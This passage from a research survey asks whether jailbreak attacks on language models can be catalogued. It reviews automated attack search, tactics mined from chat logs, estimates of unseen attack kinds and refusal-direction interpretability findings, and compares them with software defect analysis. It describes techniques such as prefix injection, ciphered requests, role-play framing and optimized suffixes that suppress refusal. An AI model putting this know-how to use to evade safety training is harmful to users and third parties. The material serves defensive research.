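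Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Ceiling*, argue that predefined strategies capped how well earlier methods could do. They break strategies into smaller components, using a psychological theory of persuasion called the Elaboration Likelihood Model. They then search for effective combinations with a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates candidates and keeps the best. They report success on more than 90 percent of requests to Claude 3.5, a model on which they say earlier methods failed completely. But Hughes and colleagues had already succeeded on 78 percent of their requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though with up to 10,000 attempts per request.

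This is good evidence that new combinations can matter a great deal to an attacker. However, the components came from a theory the researchers chose in advance, so the range of possible attacks was wider but still limited. The attack program in the more recent *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) has the same limit. It switches between strategies from a fixed library, which the paper acknowledges may keep it from discovering others.

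### Tactics in user logs

People outside any study are another possible source of new techniques. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searched for such techniques in two large public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The researchers selected 16,854 prompts that looked like jailbreaks. They read about 200 and identified 35 tactics, then asked GPT-4 to label the rest with these tactics or define new ones. GPT-4 marked 105,438 uses of a tactic. To remove duplicates, the researchers used an embedding model to group definitions whose similarity passed a threshold, which left 5,688 clusters.

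At first sight, these figures strongly support the second premise. Clustered alone, LMSYS-Chat-1M gave 2,526 clusters and WildChat gave 3,903. If the clustering worked the same way on the combined data, only about 740 clusters appeared in both collections. About 70 percent of the LMSYS-Chat-1M clusters would then have no counterpart in WildChat, and a third collection would presumably add thousands more clusters.

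But much of this variety could come from the labelling alone. GPT-4 wrote definitions one prompt at a time, and the researchers found that it could give one tactic several quite different names. They therefore grouped tactics by definition, but GPT-4 may also have defined the same tactic in different ways. The number of clusters also depends on the similarity threshold, since a looser one would have merged more of them. The tactics the paper presents as previously undocumented include putting a content warning before the harmful part, blaming the model for refusing, and wrapping the request in humour. These may well be new at a fine level of detail, but they fit fairly well into PIAtlas's classes of social engineering and scenario framing.

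The same procedure allows a rough comparison of human and automated attacks. It found 162 clusters in 400 prompts written by PAIR and 149 in 398 written by TAP. It found 510 clusters in a collection of 666 jailbreak templates that people had shared online, about twice as many per prompt. But another collection of 1,400 templates contained only 280 clusters, so human attacks are not always more varied.

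WildTeaming, the attack program in the paper, then recombines what people invented by picking several mined tactics and having a language model rewrite a harmful request with them. Against Vicuna-7B, it found at least one working attack for 93 percent of requests, about the same as PAIR's 94 percent. It did much better than PAIR at finding several different working attacks. Each program got 30 attempts per request, and its score was its average success rate at finding one, two, three, four and five dissimilar attacks. WildTeaming scored 88 percent and PAIR 60 percent. Against GPT-4, WildTeaming scored 60 percent and PAIR 45 percent.

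The studies differ in who decided that something was new, and in what they compared it with:

| Study | Starting material | Who identified new items | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Claudini* | 33 published algorithms | The researchers, by tracing each algorithm's parts | Published algorithms |
| Liu and colleagues | None | A language model | The program's own library |
| Wang and colleagues | Strategies from ten papers | The attacker model, with the researchers discussing examples | The ten papers and other known attacks |
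| *WildTeaming at Scale* | 35 tactics found by hand | GPT-4, followed by automatic clustering | Similarity between definitions |

*Claudini* used the most demanding check and found mostly recombination. The two studies that let language models decide what was new report the most discoveries, but their checks could not tell a new technique from a renamed one. A language model could also mistake a new technique for a known one. It will probably use familiar terms to explain why an unfamiliar prompt worked, so a new technique could be added to the library as "role-play". The programs also search for success rather than novelty, so nothing pushes them to explore while a known technique still works. These studies therefore give strong evidence that machines produce new combinations and very little that they produce new techniques, but they were poorly designed to detect them.

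### Estimating how much remains unseen

A tester who can't list the missing families may still be able to estimate how often they will turn up. The standard tool is the Good-Turing estimate. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it during the Second World War, when they were working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. It uses the kinds that have appeared exactly once:

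chance that the next item is of an unseen kind ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of items in the sample, and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once.

If 12 kinds of attack appear exactly once in a sample of 1,000 attacks, the estimated chance that the next attack is a new kind is 12/1,000, or 1.2 percent. The tester should therefore expect to see about 83 more attacks before meeting a new kind.

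The formula works because the next attack is about as likely to be of a new kind as an attack already in the sample is to be the only one of its kind, provided that the next attack comes from the same source. If one of the 1,000 attacks is removed at random, there is a 1.2 percent chance that its kind will not appear among the other 999, because 12 of the attacks are the only ones of their kind. The calculation doesn't assume anything about how many kinds there are or how common each one is.

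Many kinds of attack can be missing from a sample even when the next attack is unlikely to be a new kind. Ecologists estimate the number of unseen species with a related formula, roughly f₁²/(2f₂) for large samples, where f₂ is the number of species seen exactly twice. If six kinds of attack appeared twice in the hypothetical sample, the estimate would be 144/12, or 12 unseen kinds. Together they would make up only about 1.2 percent of attacks. Someone measuring coverage might accept that gap, but an attacker would need only one of the unseen kinds to succeed.

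*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods from ecology into software testing. A fuzzer samples test inputs as an ecologist samples animals, and an input's species is, for example, the path it takes through the program's code. Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 8 in 10 million. If every input that triggers a bug also counts as a new species, this figure is an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a bug. Testers can use this limit to decide when to stop.

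The total number of species is harder to estimate. At 12 hours, the formula gave an estimate of about 6,370 paths in all. After a week, when the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and was finding almost no new ones, the estimate was 5,408.

### Why the estimate breaks down for jailbreaks

A Good-Turing estimate describes only the source of the sample. Böhme notes that the statistics for a fuzzing run apply only to inputs the fuzzer could generate from its seeds and mutations. After the jailbreak program AutoDAN-Turbo ran 3,000 iterations without finding a new strategy, a tester might have put the chance of another at about one in 3,000 per iteration. Although the program had nearly exhausted the strategies it could find by itself, its library then grew by at least 12 when the researchers added seven from other people's papers.

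The estimate also assumes that the source stays the same, but many searches change as they learn. AFL builds on its earlier discoveries, so a bug can become more likely to appear as the run goes on. Böhme's 2018 tests suggested that the estimates still worked reasonably well for AFL. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that standard estimators consistently and substantially understated the risk for fuzzers of this type. An engineer who relied on them might need a run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. They proposed new estimators to correct for this. TAP and GPTFuzzer also build on their earlier results, so standard estimates for them probably have the same bias.

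Attackers who respond to a defence cause a more serious problem. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical example perfectly blocks every kind of attack in the sample, and attackers give up those kinds. Any attack that still succeeds must be of a kind that wasn't in the sample, so the chance that the next successful attack is of a new kind rises from 1.2 percent to 100 percent. Real blocks are imperfect, but smaller shifts do occur. Role-play nearly disappeared from the Meta-Attacker's successes once the Defender had trained against it, and competitors facing live defences disguised their text far more often than benchmark designers did.

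*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for calculating an upper limit on the chance of an unseen failure. The limit remains valid even if a developer checks it after every test. Li, Hays and colleagues tried the method on records of AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. They needed about 3,000 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new category was below 10 percent.

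The guarantee requires the test tasks to come from the same mix as the tasks in later use, or from a mix that differs in a known way. Li and colleagues explain that some such condition is unavoidable, because past tests would carry no information about future ones if the chance of something new could change arbitrarily from one test to the next. Ordinary users may satisfy the condition approximately, but a determined attacker has a strong incentive to violate it.

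A separate difficulty is that the estimate depends on how the same attacks are labeled, even if attackers never change. In the hypothetical sample, if an annotator splits "disguised spelling" into a category for each kind of disguise, and 30 of the new categories contain one attack each, the number of kinds seen once rises from 12 to 42 and the estimate rises from 1.2 to 4.2 percent. If every distinct text counted as its own kind and none repeated, the estimate would be 100 percent. With only two kinds, "role-play" and "everything else", it would almost certainly be zero.

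Automatic labelling usually pushes the estimate upwards. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula to judge how thoroughly sampling has covered the possible outputs. It grouped texts by their wording, so paraphrases counted as separate items and increased the number seen only once. The paper therefore treats its estimates as upper limits. The clusters in *WildTeaming at Scale* could have the same bias if GPT-4 described one tactic in several ways.

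Attacks with several labels distort the estimate further. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary program. After 99 test runs, four pieces of its code have been reached exactly once. The hundredth run enters a rarely used section, and the number of pieces reached exactly once jumps to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. The paper instead counts runs. Three of the 100 runs reached something that no other run did, so the estimate is 3 percent. On eight real programs, the typical error of this approach was about a fifth of the usual method's. An analyst using PIAtlas, which often gives one attack several techniques, would need the same correction, because a single elaborate prompt could otherwise be counted as half a dozen discoveries.

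A Good-Turing estimate for jailbreaks would therefore be meaningful only for a specified attack source and defence, and a set of labels the analyst fixed before looking at the sample. The analyst would also need a new sample each time the developer changed the defence, because people may have stopped using the attacks in the old one.

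## Whether different jailbreaks share a small set of causes

Labeling attacks by their text can produce an almost unlimited number of categories, such as the thousands of clusters from user logs. An analyst could instead group attacks by cause, and many differently labeled attacks might share a few causes.

The third premise of the argument against finite lists is that jailbreaks do not come from a small set of removable defects. To refute it, someone would have to show that the causes are few and that developers could remove them without ruining the model.

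### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) made the best-known proposal in *Jailbroken*, which traces jailbreaks to two failure modes of safety training.

One cause of jailbreaks is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In prefix injection, the attacker tells the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model tends to follow it. A refusal is then unlikely, because refusals seldom follow enthusiastic agreement in ordinary text.

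The other cause is mismatched generalization. A model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does. A large model may have learned from web pages to read an encoding that never appeared in its safety examples. It can then follow an encoded request that it would tend to refuse in plain text.

Wei and colleagues tested these explanations on 32 harmful requests, partly by changing the feature that was supposed to make an attack work. Prefix injection succeeded on 7 requests to GPT-4, but on only 2 when a neutral greeting replaced the agreeable phrase. Another attack, which forbids the usual wording of a refusal, succeeded on 8 requests, but on none when the rules encouraged that wording instead. The drop from 7 to 2 could be partly chance, but the drop from 8 to 0 is harder to attribute to chance.

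The most telling comparison for mismatched generalization is between GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5. An attack that encoded both the request and the answer succeeded 34 percent of the time on GPT-4 and 3 percent on GPT-3.5, which mostly failed to understand the request. This is what one would expect if GPT-4's ability to read the encoding extended further than its safety training. But Wei and colleagues had no access to either model's weights or training data, and they describe their confirmation as indirect.

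The two failure modes helped in inventing new attacks, which makes them more valuable than an explanation that only fits known ones, but they are much less useful for predicting which attacks will succeed. On Claude v1.3, every role-play attack failed, while the attack that forbids refusal wording succeeded 16 percent of the time and one that forbids long words succeeded 25 percent of the time. Wei and colleagues attribute all three to competing objectives. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. If so, the training stopped one family of attacks but not others with the same supposed cause.

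Many attacks also fit both explanations. The most successful attack on GPT-4, with a 94 percent success rate, combined techniques based on each failure mode. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses combined attacks to test mismatched generalization. Its hypothesis is that a combination can fall outside what safety training covered even if the model resists each technique alone. This is plausible, but a combination may also contain more instructions that compete with refusal, so its success would not clearly favour one explanation.

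### A third cause and a mixed class

Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) extend the scheme in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. They picture a model's training as overlapping regions of text. The largest holds everything from general training, including the responses labeled helpful and those labeled harmful in the alignment data.

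Competing objectives arise where the helpful and harmful regions overlap, and mismatched generalization arises where the alignment data has no coverage. An additional cause, lack of robustness, arises where parts of the harmful region have too few training examples, so a small change to the input can defeat a refusal. A fourth class contains attacks that combine at least two of these causes.

The regions make the definitions clearer, but nobody can draw their boundaries for a real model. For example, an analyst has no way to measure whether a request in an unusual style lies outside the alignment data or in a thinly covered part of it.

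Similar attacks can be placed under different causes. Peláez-González and colleagues put TAP under lack of robustness and another method, in which an attacker model also writes prompts until one works, under competing objectives, even though the two searches could produce the same prompt. They also class inserting an agreeable opening into the model's reply as mismatched generalization, while Wei and colleagues class asking the model for such an opening as competing objectives. In both cases, the model continues from an agreement it would rarely have produced by itself.

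An optimized suffix could fit almost any category in this scheme. GCG optimizes the suffix to make the model's response open with agreement, which suggests competing objectives. Safety training probably includes few nonsense strings, which suggests mismatched generalization. Peláez-González and colleagues classify it as a lack of robustness, meaning that small changes to an input greatly alter a network's output. Researchers have to look at what a suffix changes inside the model to choose between these explanations based on evidence.

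### The refusal direction

A language model represents every token at each layer as a long list of numbers called an activation. A direction is a fixed pattern of change in those numbers. Researchers can find a direction for refusal by comparing a model's average activation on harmful requests with its average on harmless ones.

Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that the averages were (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives a direction of length one:

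r = (0.6, 0.8)

Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results measures how strongly a new activation, say (7, 1), expresses this direction, r: 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5. Subtracting 5 times r, which is (3, 4), erases the direction and leaves (4, −3), whose strength along r is zero. The calculation is the same for real activations, which have thousands of numbers.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a direction of this kind in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Models stopped refusing most harmful requests when the researchers erased the direction throughout the model, and refused harmless requests when they added it. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

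Erasing the direction evidently left Llama-2 7B with some other way to produce refusals. With the direction erased, the model complied with 79.9 percent of 159 harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but with only 22.6 percent when it had its default system prompt, which includes safety guidelines. Qwen 7B complied with more than 70 percent either way.

In an experiment that bears on how to classify suffix attacks, Arditi and colleagues also gave a small Qwen model 128 harmful requests in three forms: alone, with an optimized suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal direction stayed strongly active with the random suffix, but with the optimized one its activation fell to about the level of harmless requests. Attention heads draw information from earlier tokens, and with the optimized suffix, the heads that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their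 attention from the request to the suffix.

A random suffix is also unlike anything in safety training, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the result. Mismatched generalization would fit almost any outcome if it required only that GCG had found one of the particular unfamiliar strings on which safety training fails. On the simplest reading of competing objectives, the model would form a strong refusal signal and another aim would outweigh it, but here the signal hardly formed. Lack of robustness fits best, though it mostly restates that a short string had a large effect. The experiment covered only one suffix and one model.

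### Restoring refusal under attack

Later studies compared several kinds of attack. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) collected successful attacks on three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using GCG, PAIR, a genetic algorithm called AutoDAN, and a set of human-written templates. For each method, they calculated how activations changed on average from the plain requests to the attacks.

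Yu, Do and colleagues compared these changes with the refusal direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. All four methods moved activations against the refusal direction much more than expected by chance. The researchers then reran the successful attacks while holding the refusal component at its average level for the plain harmful requests. Success rates fell sharply for every method, and the quality of the models' text did not decline. They conclude that the attacks share a universal mechanism.

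In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests on four open models. For each type that worked well, they computed a "jailbreak vector", the average difference between a model's activations with and without the jailbreak. They then subtracted one type's vector from the model's activations while it processed successful attacks of every type.

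A vector from one type of jailbreak also worked against other types, which would be unlikely if the types worked in unrelated ways. On average, between 0 and 14 percent of attacks still succeeded, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 57 to 71 percent when the researchers subtracted a random vector of the same length. Vectors from GCG's unreadable suffixes stopped every attack tested, including attacks in fluent English, on the three models for which the researchers built them. Vectors also worked across the categories of competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

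These are the strongest results in favour of a shared cause, but neither experiment shows how the attacks weakened refusal. Arditi and colleagues could make models refuse harmless requests by adding the refusal direction, so restoring it would probably stop a jailbreak however the jailbreak worked. Subtracting a jailbreak vector may have much the same effect.

Other measurements by Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery suggest that the earlier steps differ. The jailbreak vectors mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, so they overlapped considerably, but a large part of each was distinct. Activations also clustered by jailbreak type, and GCG formed its own cluster even though its suffixes varied from request to request.

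The researchers also tested whether jailbreaks work by making a request look less harmful to the model. They built a direction for harmfulness and found that most of the successful attacks weakened it. But the attacks that weakened it most were not the most successful, and on the Qwen model an attack that succeeded 97 percent of the time seemed to weaken it less than others did.

Harmfulness and refusal may be separate signals. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's request and a different refusal direction in the tokens that follow it. One jailbreak could therefore keep the model from registering the harm, while another could suppress the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal in place, though the model would comply in both cases. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that what they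 call the refusal direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

### More than one direction

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) dispute the claim that a single direction controls refusal. They used gradients to search for directions that make a model refuse when added. Erasing the same direction also had to make the model answer harmful requests while leaving its replies to harmless ones largely unchanged. They found whole regions of such directions, which they call cones.

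In the two-number example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would form a cone if they and every mixture of them, including (0.6, 0.8), had both properties. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, though some directions in the larger cones worked poorly.

A cone can contain just one mechanism, because two directions at right angles in one layer can still affect each other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore ran a stricter search for directions that kept their usual strength at every layer when another was erased, and found several. On one small Gemma model, erasing more of these directions at once led to more successful attacks, and erasing four or more worked better than erasing the original refusal direction. That would be surprising if they were all versions of one mechanism.

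They also used GCG to search for suffixes that suppressed one of these independent directions, and these suffixes succeeded 36 percent of the time. An attacker can therefore influence the direction through ordinary input. But the search also favored suffixes that made the model begin its reply agreeably, as GCG normally does, so suppressing the direction may not have caused all of those successes.

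The number of directions also depends on what researchers count as refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, some for safety and others because a request was unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, yet steering a model along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that all the kinds share a core set of features, and that each kind also has some features of its own that mainly affect the style of the refusal.

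These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Most attacks studied so far weaken the main refusal direction, and models also have other directions that can control refusal. Those other directions matter to developers because an attacker who can no longer suppress the main one might target another. The evidence comes from open models, mostly with fewer than 15 billion weights, so leading models may be organized differently.

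### What predicts transfer

Transfer between models is another source of evidence about causes, because a prompt that works on several independently trained models probably exploits something they have in common.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran the largest study of this kind, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each from 20 open models. They used 10,000 harmless prompts to measure how similar two models were. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then measured how much the two models' lists overlapped.

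Attacks that were strong on one model tended to succeed on another, especially when the models were similar. No pair of highly similar models had poor transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. Angell and colleagues then made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In one of the three pairs, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, attacks built on the imitating model became more likely to work on the model it had imitated. The imitating model never saw the other model's replies to harmful requests, so it could not simply have copied weaknesses in that model's refusals.

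Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw than safety training's failure to generalize. The imitation experiment is good evidence that shared representations help attacks transfer, but it doesn't show that there is a deeper flaw. If two models represent text in similar ways, similar safety training would probably fail on the same inputs in both, so the failure to generalize would itself explain the transfer.

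A later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that persona attacks transferred far more often than ciphers. It suggests that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models, which would mean that jailbreaks have at least two causes. But model ability may explain part of the difference, because the smallest of the 20 models had only half a billion weights and may have been unable to read some ciphers, as GPT-3.5 was in the earlier test.

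Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) measured which features predict whether an optimized suffix transfers from one request to another. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, they used GCG to generate 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

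Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5 percent of the variation in success. On most models, the best predictor was how far a suffix pushed activations away from the refusal direction. Considered alone, an increase of one standard deviation in this push multiplied the odds of success by about 4 on the least sensitive model and 35 on the most sensitive. On Vicuna, the strength of the refusal signal before the attack mattered more than the push when all the features were considered together. Changes at right angles to the refusal direction mattered less and helped on only some models.

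To check whether the push contributed to success, they changed GCG's loss to reward the push. In a test on one model, the success rate rose from 1.4 to at most 2.1 percent. The gain is small, but it supports the idea that the push contributes to success.

The push is an informative way to sort suffixes because it predicts success on requests that the search never used. But it would be a poor basis for an attack taxonomy, since a tester has to run the model to measure it. It is also close to the outcome it predicts, because a suffix that greatly weakens the refusal signal will produce fewer refusals. The push also doesn't explain why some unreadable strings weaken the signal and others don't.

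### Useful features or bugs

Researchers had a similar argument about image classifiers, which can mistake a dog for a cat after tiny changes to a picture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that such changes exploit real patterns in the data. For example, some faint textures may help a classifier recognise cats in ordinary photographs even though people don't notice them. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, because a small change to the picture can reverse them.

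Their main experiment started with ordinary labelled pictures. They altered each picture slightly so that a classifier assigned it to a different class, then changed its label to match the mistake. A picture that people would still call a dog now had the label "cat". They trained a new classifier on these apparently mislabelled pictures, and it did far better than chance on normal pictures with correct labels. The tiny changes must therefore have carried information useful for recognising real cats. According to Ball, Hasrati and colleagues' summary of the result, different models tend to learn similar non-robust features, which could also explain transfer.

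The journal *Distill* published several replies in 2019. Preetum Nakkiran altered pictures in ways that fooled one classifier but did not transfer to others. A new classifier trained on the altered pictures learned little about real ones, so the changes seemed to be bugs in one network. Eric Wallace showed that a classifier could also learn useful patterns from unaltered pictures paired with another model's wrong labels. On this view, the original experiment was partly a case of one model learning from another through its mistakes. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that bugs like Nakkiran's exist, and noted that their failure to transfer supported the link between transfer and shared features.

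Recent work on language models points to a similar division. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares attacks on a model's input with attacks made directly on its internal activations. The internal attacks jailbroke the models they targeted but did not transfer to others, because each model arranges its activations differently. The paper also proves, for a simple case, that two networks can give identical outputs for every input and still arrange their activations differently. Its later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, proposes that internal attacks transfer only when the models' activations are arranged the same way.

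The comparison with images is limited because, as Wei and colleagues point out, a jailbreak draws out an ability the model has, while an altered picture causes an error. But the point about useful features applies even more clearly to jailbreaks. The wizard play works because the model can write fiction, and a ciphered request works because it can read ciphers. A developer who removed those abilities would stop the attacks but lose something users want. Nakkiran's bugs are closer to defects, because a developer could remove them without losing anything useful, but it is unclear how many jailbreaks are like them.

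### Whether a broad cause can guide a repair

A cause that covers every jailbreak may be too general to help a developer decide what to change. For example, every jailbreak succeeds because some input outweighs a learned tendency to refuse, but no engineer could design a fix from that explanation.

Wei and colleagues argue that competing objectives arise because training rewards safety but also penalises a model for moving too far from what it learned earlier. They doubt that more data or larger models would resolve this conflict, and suggest that developers may need to include human values from the start of general training.

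Mismatched generalization does suggest extending safety training to the areas it missed. But a developer would first have to find those areas, which again means searching for attack families. Lack of robustness presents the same difficulty, because the remedy is to add examples wherever coverage is thin. Wei and colleagues recommend that safety mechanisms be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which is a sensible standard but not a method for meeting it.

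The refusal direction is a better candidate for a shared cause because researchers can measure it, change it and see whether attacks stop working. Yu, Do and colleagues used it to train models to refuse harmful requests even when the refusal component is suppressed, and reported lower success rates for a range of attacks on three models. They did not need a list of attack families. A shared cause can therefore be specific enough to guide a defense, at least for the attacks and models they tested.

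Even so, models use the refusal direction to refuse, so it is not a defect that a developer can simply remove, like an unprotected database query. The defect, if there is one, would be whatever lets so many different inputs suppress that direction, and nobody has yet traced this to a particular flaw that a developer could correct. These studies therefore do not refute the third premise, though its supporters can no longer assume that attacks work in unrelated ways because they look unrelated.

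## How software vulnerabilities trace back to defects in code

The third premise contrasts jailbreaks with software exploits. A programmer can often stop many exploits by correcting one mistake. Engineers can describe this relationship precisely because they name and count mistakes separately from the attacks that use them.

### Defects, exploits and two public catalogues

A defect is a removable flaw in code or design. An exploit is an input that uses a defect to make a program do something its developers meant to prevent. One defect can allow any number of exploits, and each exploit is the software equivalent of an attack instance.

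Engineers also keep two public catalogues. Each entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) records a reported vulnerability in particular versions of a product. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American non-profit MITRE maintains, lists the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities, such as copying data without checking its size (CWE-120). GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page of an online vulnerability database, lists CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in certain versions of the code-storage platform GitLab, under the weakness class CWE-1427. That class covers the same kind of mistake in any product.

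CWE classes group programmers' mistakes, whereas jailbreak attack families group the texts that attackers write. PIAtlas and the other jailbreak taxonomies are therefore more like CAPEC, MITRE's separate catalogue of attack patterns, than CWE. The closest equivalent to CWE in jailbreak research is a short list of proposed causes, such as competing objectives, but these are far less specific than a coding mistake like "copying data without checking its size".

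### One missing check

If a program reserves 64 bytes of memory for a user's name but copies in however many bytes arrive, a longer name overwrites whatever is next to it in memory. There are about 3 × 10^156 possible names of exactly 65 bytes, far more than the 10^90 suffixes that GCG could try, and all of these names overflow the reserved space. Some overflows only crash the program, but others overwrite the neighbouring data with values the attacker chose and may let the attacker take control.

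Nobody could list all the dangerous names, but the programmer doesn't need a list. One line before the copy is enough:

`if (length > 64) return ERROR;`

This line stops every overlong name, including those no attacker has thought of yet, because it tests for the one feature that every exploit of this defect needs, rather than looking for suspicious text. A lasting repair of a jailbreak family would likewise have to test for a feature that every attack in the family needs.

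Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, describes a flaw in FreeType, a library that draws fonts in Google's Chrome browser. A font can contain images, and each image's header gives its width and height as 32-bit numbers. FreeType shortened these to 16 bits, which leaves only the remainder after division by 65,536, so a width of 65,537 would become 1. It reserved memory for the smaller size but then read in the image at its original size, writing past the end of that memory.

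FreeType's developers had already fixed an overflow in the same function in 2014 by rejecting any image with more than 32,767 rows or columns. But they checked the copied values after they had been shortened, so a huge image could pass as a tiny one. The 2020 fix moved the check a few lines earlier and applied it to the numbers in the header. Stone points out that putting the check there in 2014 would have prevented both overflows. The two flaws have separate CVE entries, so the number of entries is not a reliable count of defects either.

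### From thousands of crashes to a few defects

A fuzzer that finds a missing check may record thousands of crashing inputs, and a tester wants to know how many defects caused them. One common method groups crashes that share the last few functions on the call stack, the list of functions that were still running when the program crashed. The fuzzer AFL instead counts a crash as unique if the input took a new path through the code.

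Both methods group some crashes incorrectly. If a program can reach one defect through several functions, the crashes from that defect fall into several groups. If two defects both cause a crash in the same shared function, their crashes may end up in one group.

Klees, Ruef and colleagues measured these errors in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018). They fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small tool for decoding names in compiled programs, then applied its developers' later patches and recorded which crashes each one stopped. The fuzzer AFL had counted 57,142 crashing inputs as unique, but nine patches fixed them all. Grouping crashes by call stack came closer but still counted each defect many times. It also merged some defects, since about 16 percent of the groups for one defect contained crashes from another. A tester who kept one crash per group could therefore discard the only evidence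 of a second defect.

A patch can confirm which defect caused a crash, because if correcting one piece of code stops the crash, the crash depended on that code. Like software fuzzers, GPTFuzzer collects thousands of successful inputs, but its users have no patch to apply. The nearest equivalent is to restore a model's refusal signal and see which jailbreaks stop working, though this doesn't show how each attack weakened the signal.

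Defects can remain unfixed after they are found. Anthropic (2026) uses the term "candidate" for each distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude reports, until someone reviews it. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, there were 23,019 candidates from 281 open-source projects by late May 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, but the projects had fixed only 97.

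### Variants of known flaws

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the software's developers have released a patch. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for such flaws, studies the ones that attackers are known to have used. Stone found that 6 of the 24 detected in 2020 were closely related to already public flaws. Some attackers needed to change only a line or two of an earlier exploit.

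The share was higher two years later. Stone (2022) counted 18 exploited zero-days up to mid-June, and at least nine were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* reports 17 variants out of 41 for all of 2022.

Variants survive because developers often block the path one exploit took without fixing the underlying mistake. This happened with JScript, an old scripting engine in Internet Explorer. The engine failed to keep track of certain variables, so it could free their memory while a script was still using it. Between late 2018 and early 2020, the same attackers exploited four flaws of this type with the same technique. Each time, Microsoft patched only particular variables and functions, and one patch failed to stop the exploit it was meant for. Microsoft patched a fifth flaw of the same type in April 2020.

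Stone recommends variant analysis as the remedy. An engineer first works out the root cause of a flaw, then looks for the same mistake elsewhere in the code, examines the rest of the faulty component, and finds out why existing fuzzers missed the flaw. The engineer should also compare the proposed patch with the root cause. Stone calls a patch correct if it stops all exploitation of the flaw and comprehensive if it applies the fix everywhere it is needed.

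Software developers who block only one path to a flaw make the mistake that critics of finite lists of attacks complain about, because this is much like blocking one leaked jailbreak prompt. But with software, an investigator can often say exactly what a complete patch would have contained. One iOS patch, for example, checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. When a model has learned to refuse one kind of role-play, nobody can yet inspect it and identify what the fix left out.

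Variants made up less than half of the exploited flaws in both 2020 and 2022. The true share may differ, because Stone's figures include only detected attacks, and defenders may be better at spotting attacks that resemble old ones. Still, attackers evidently keep finding unrelated defects, so software developers will always have more to patch too.

### Removing a whole class of defects

Developers can sometimes prevent almost all defects of one kind without hunting for each instance. Parameterised queries do this for SQL injection. The program first sends the database a command with a placeholder where a value, such as a customer's name, belongs. The database fixes the command's structure before it receives the name, so it can treat the name only as a value. However, a programmer who pastes names straight into commands elsewhere in the program will create the defect again.

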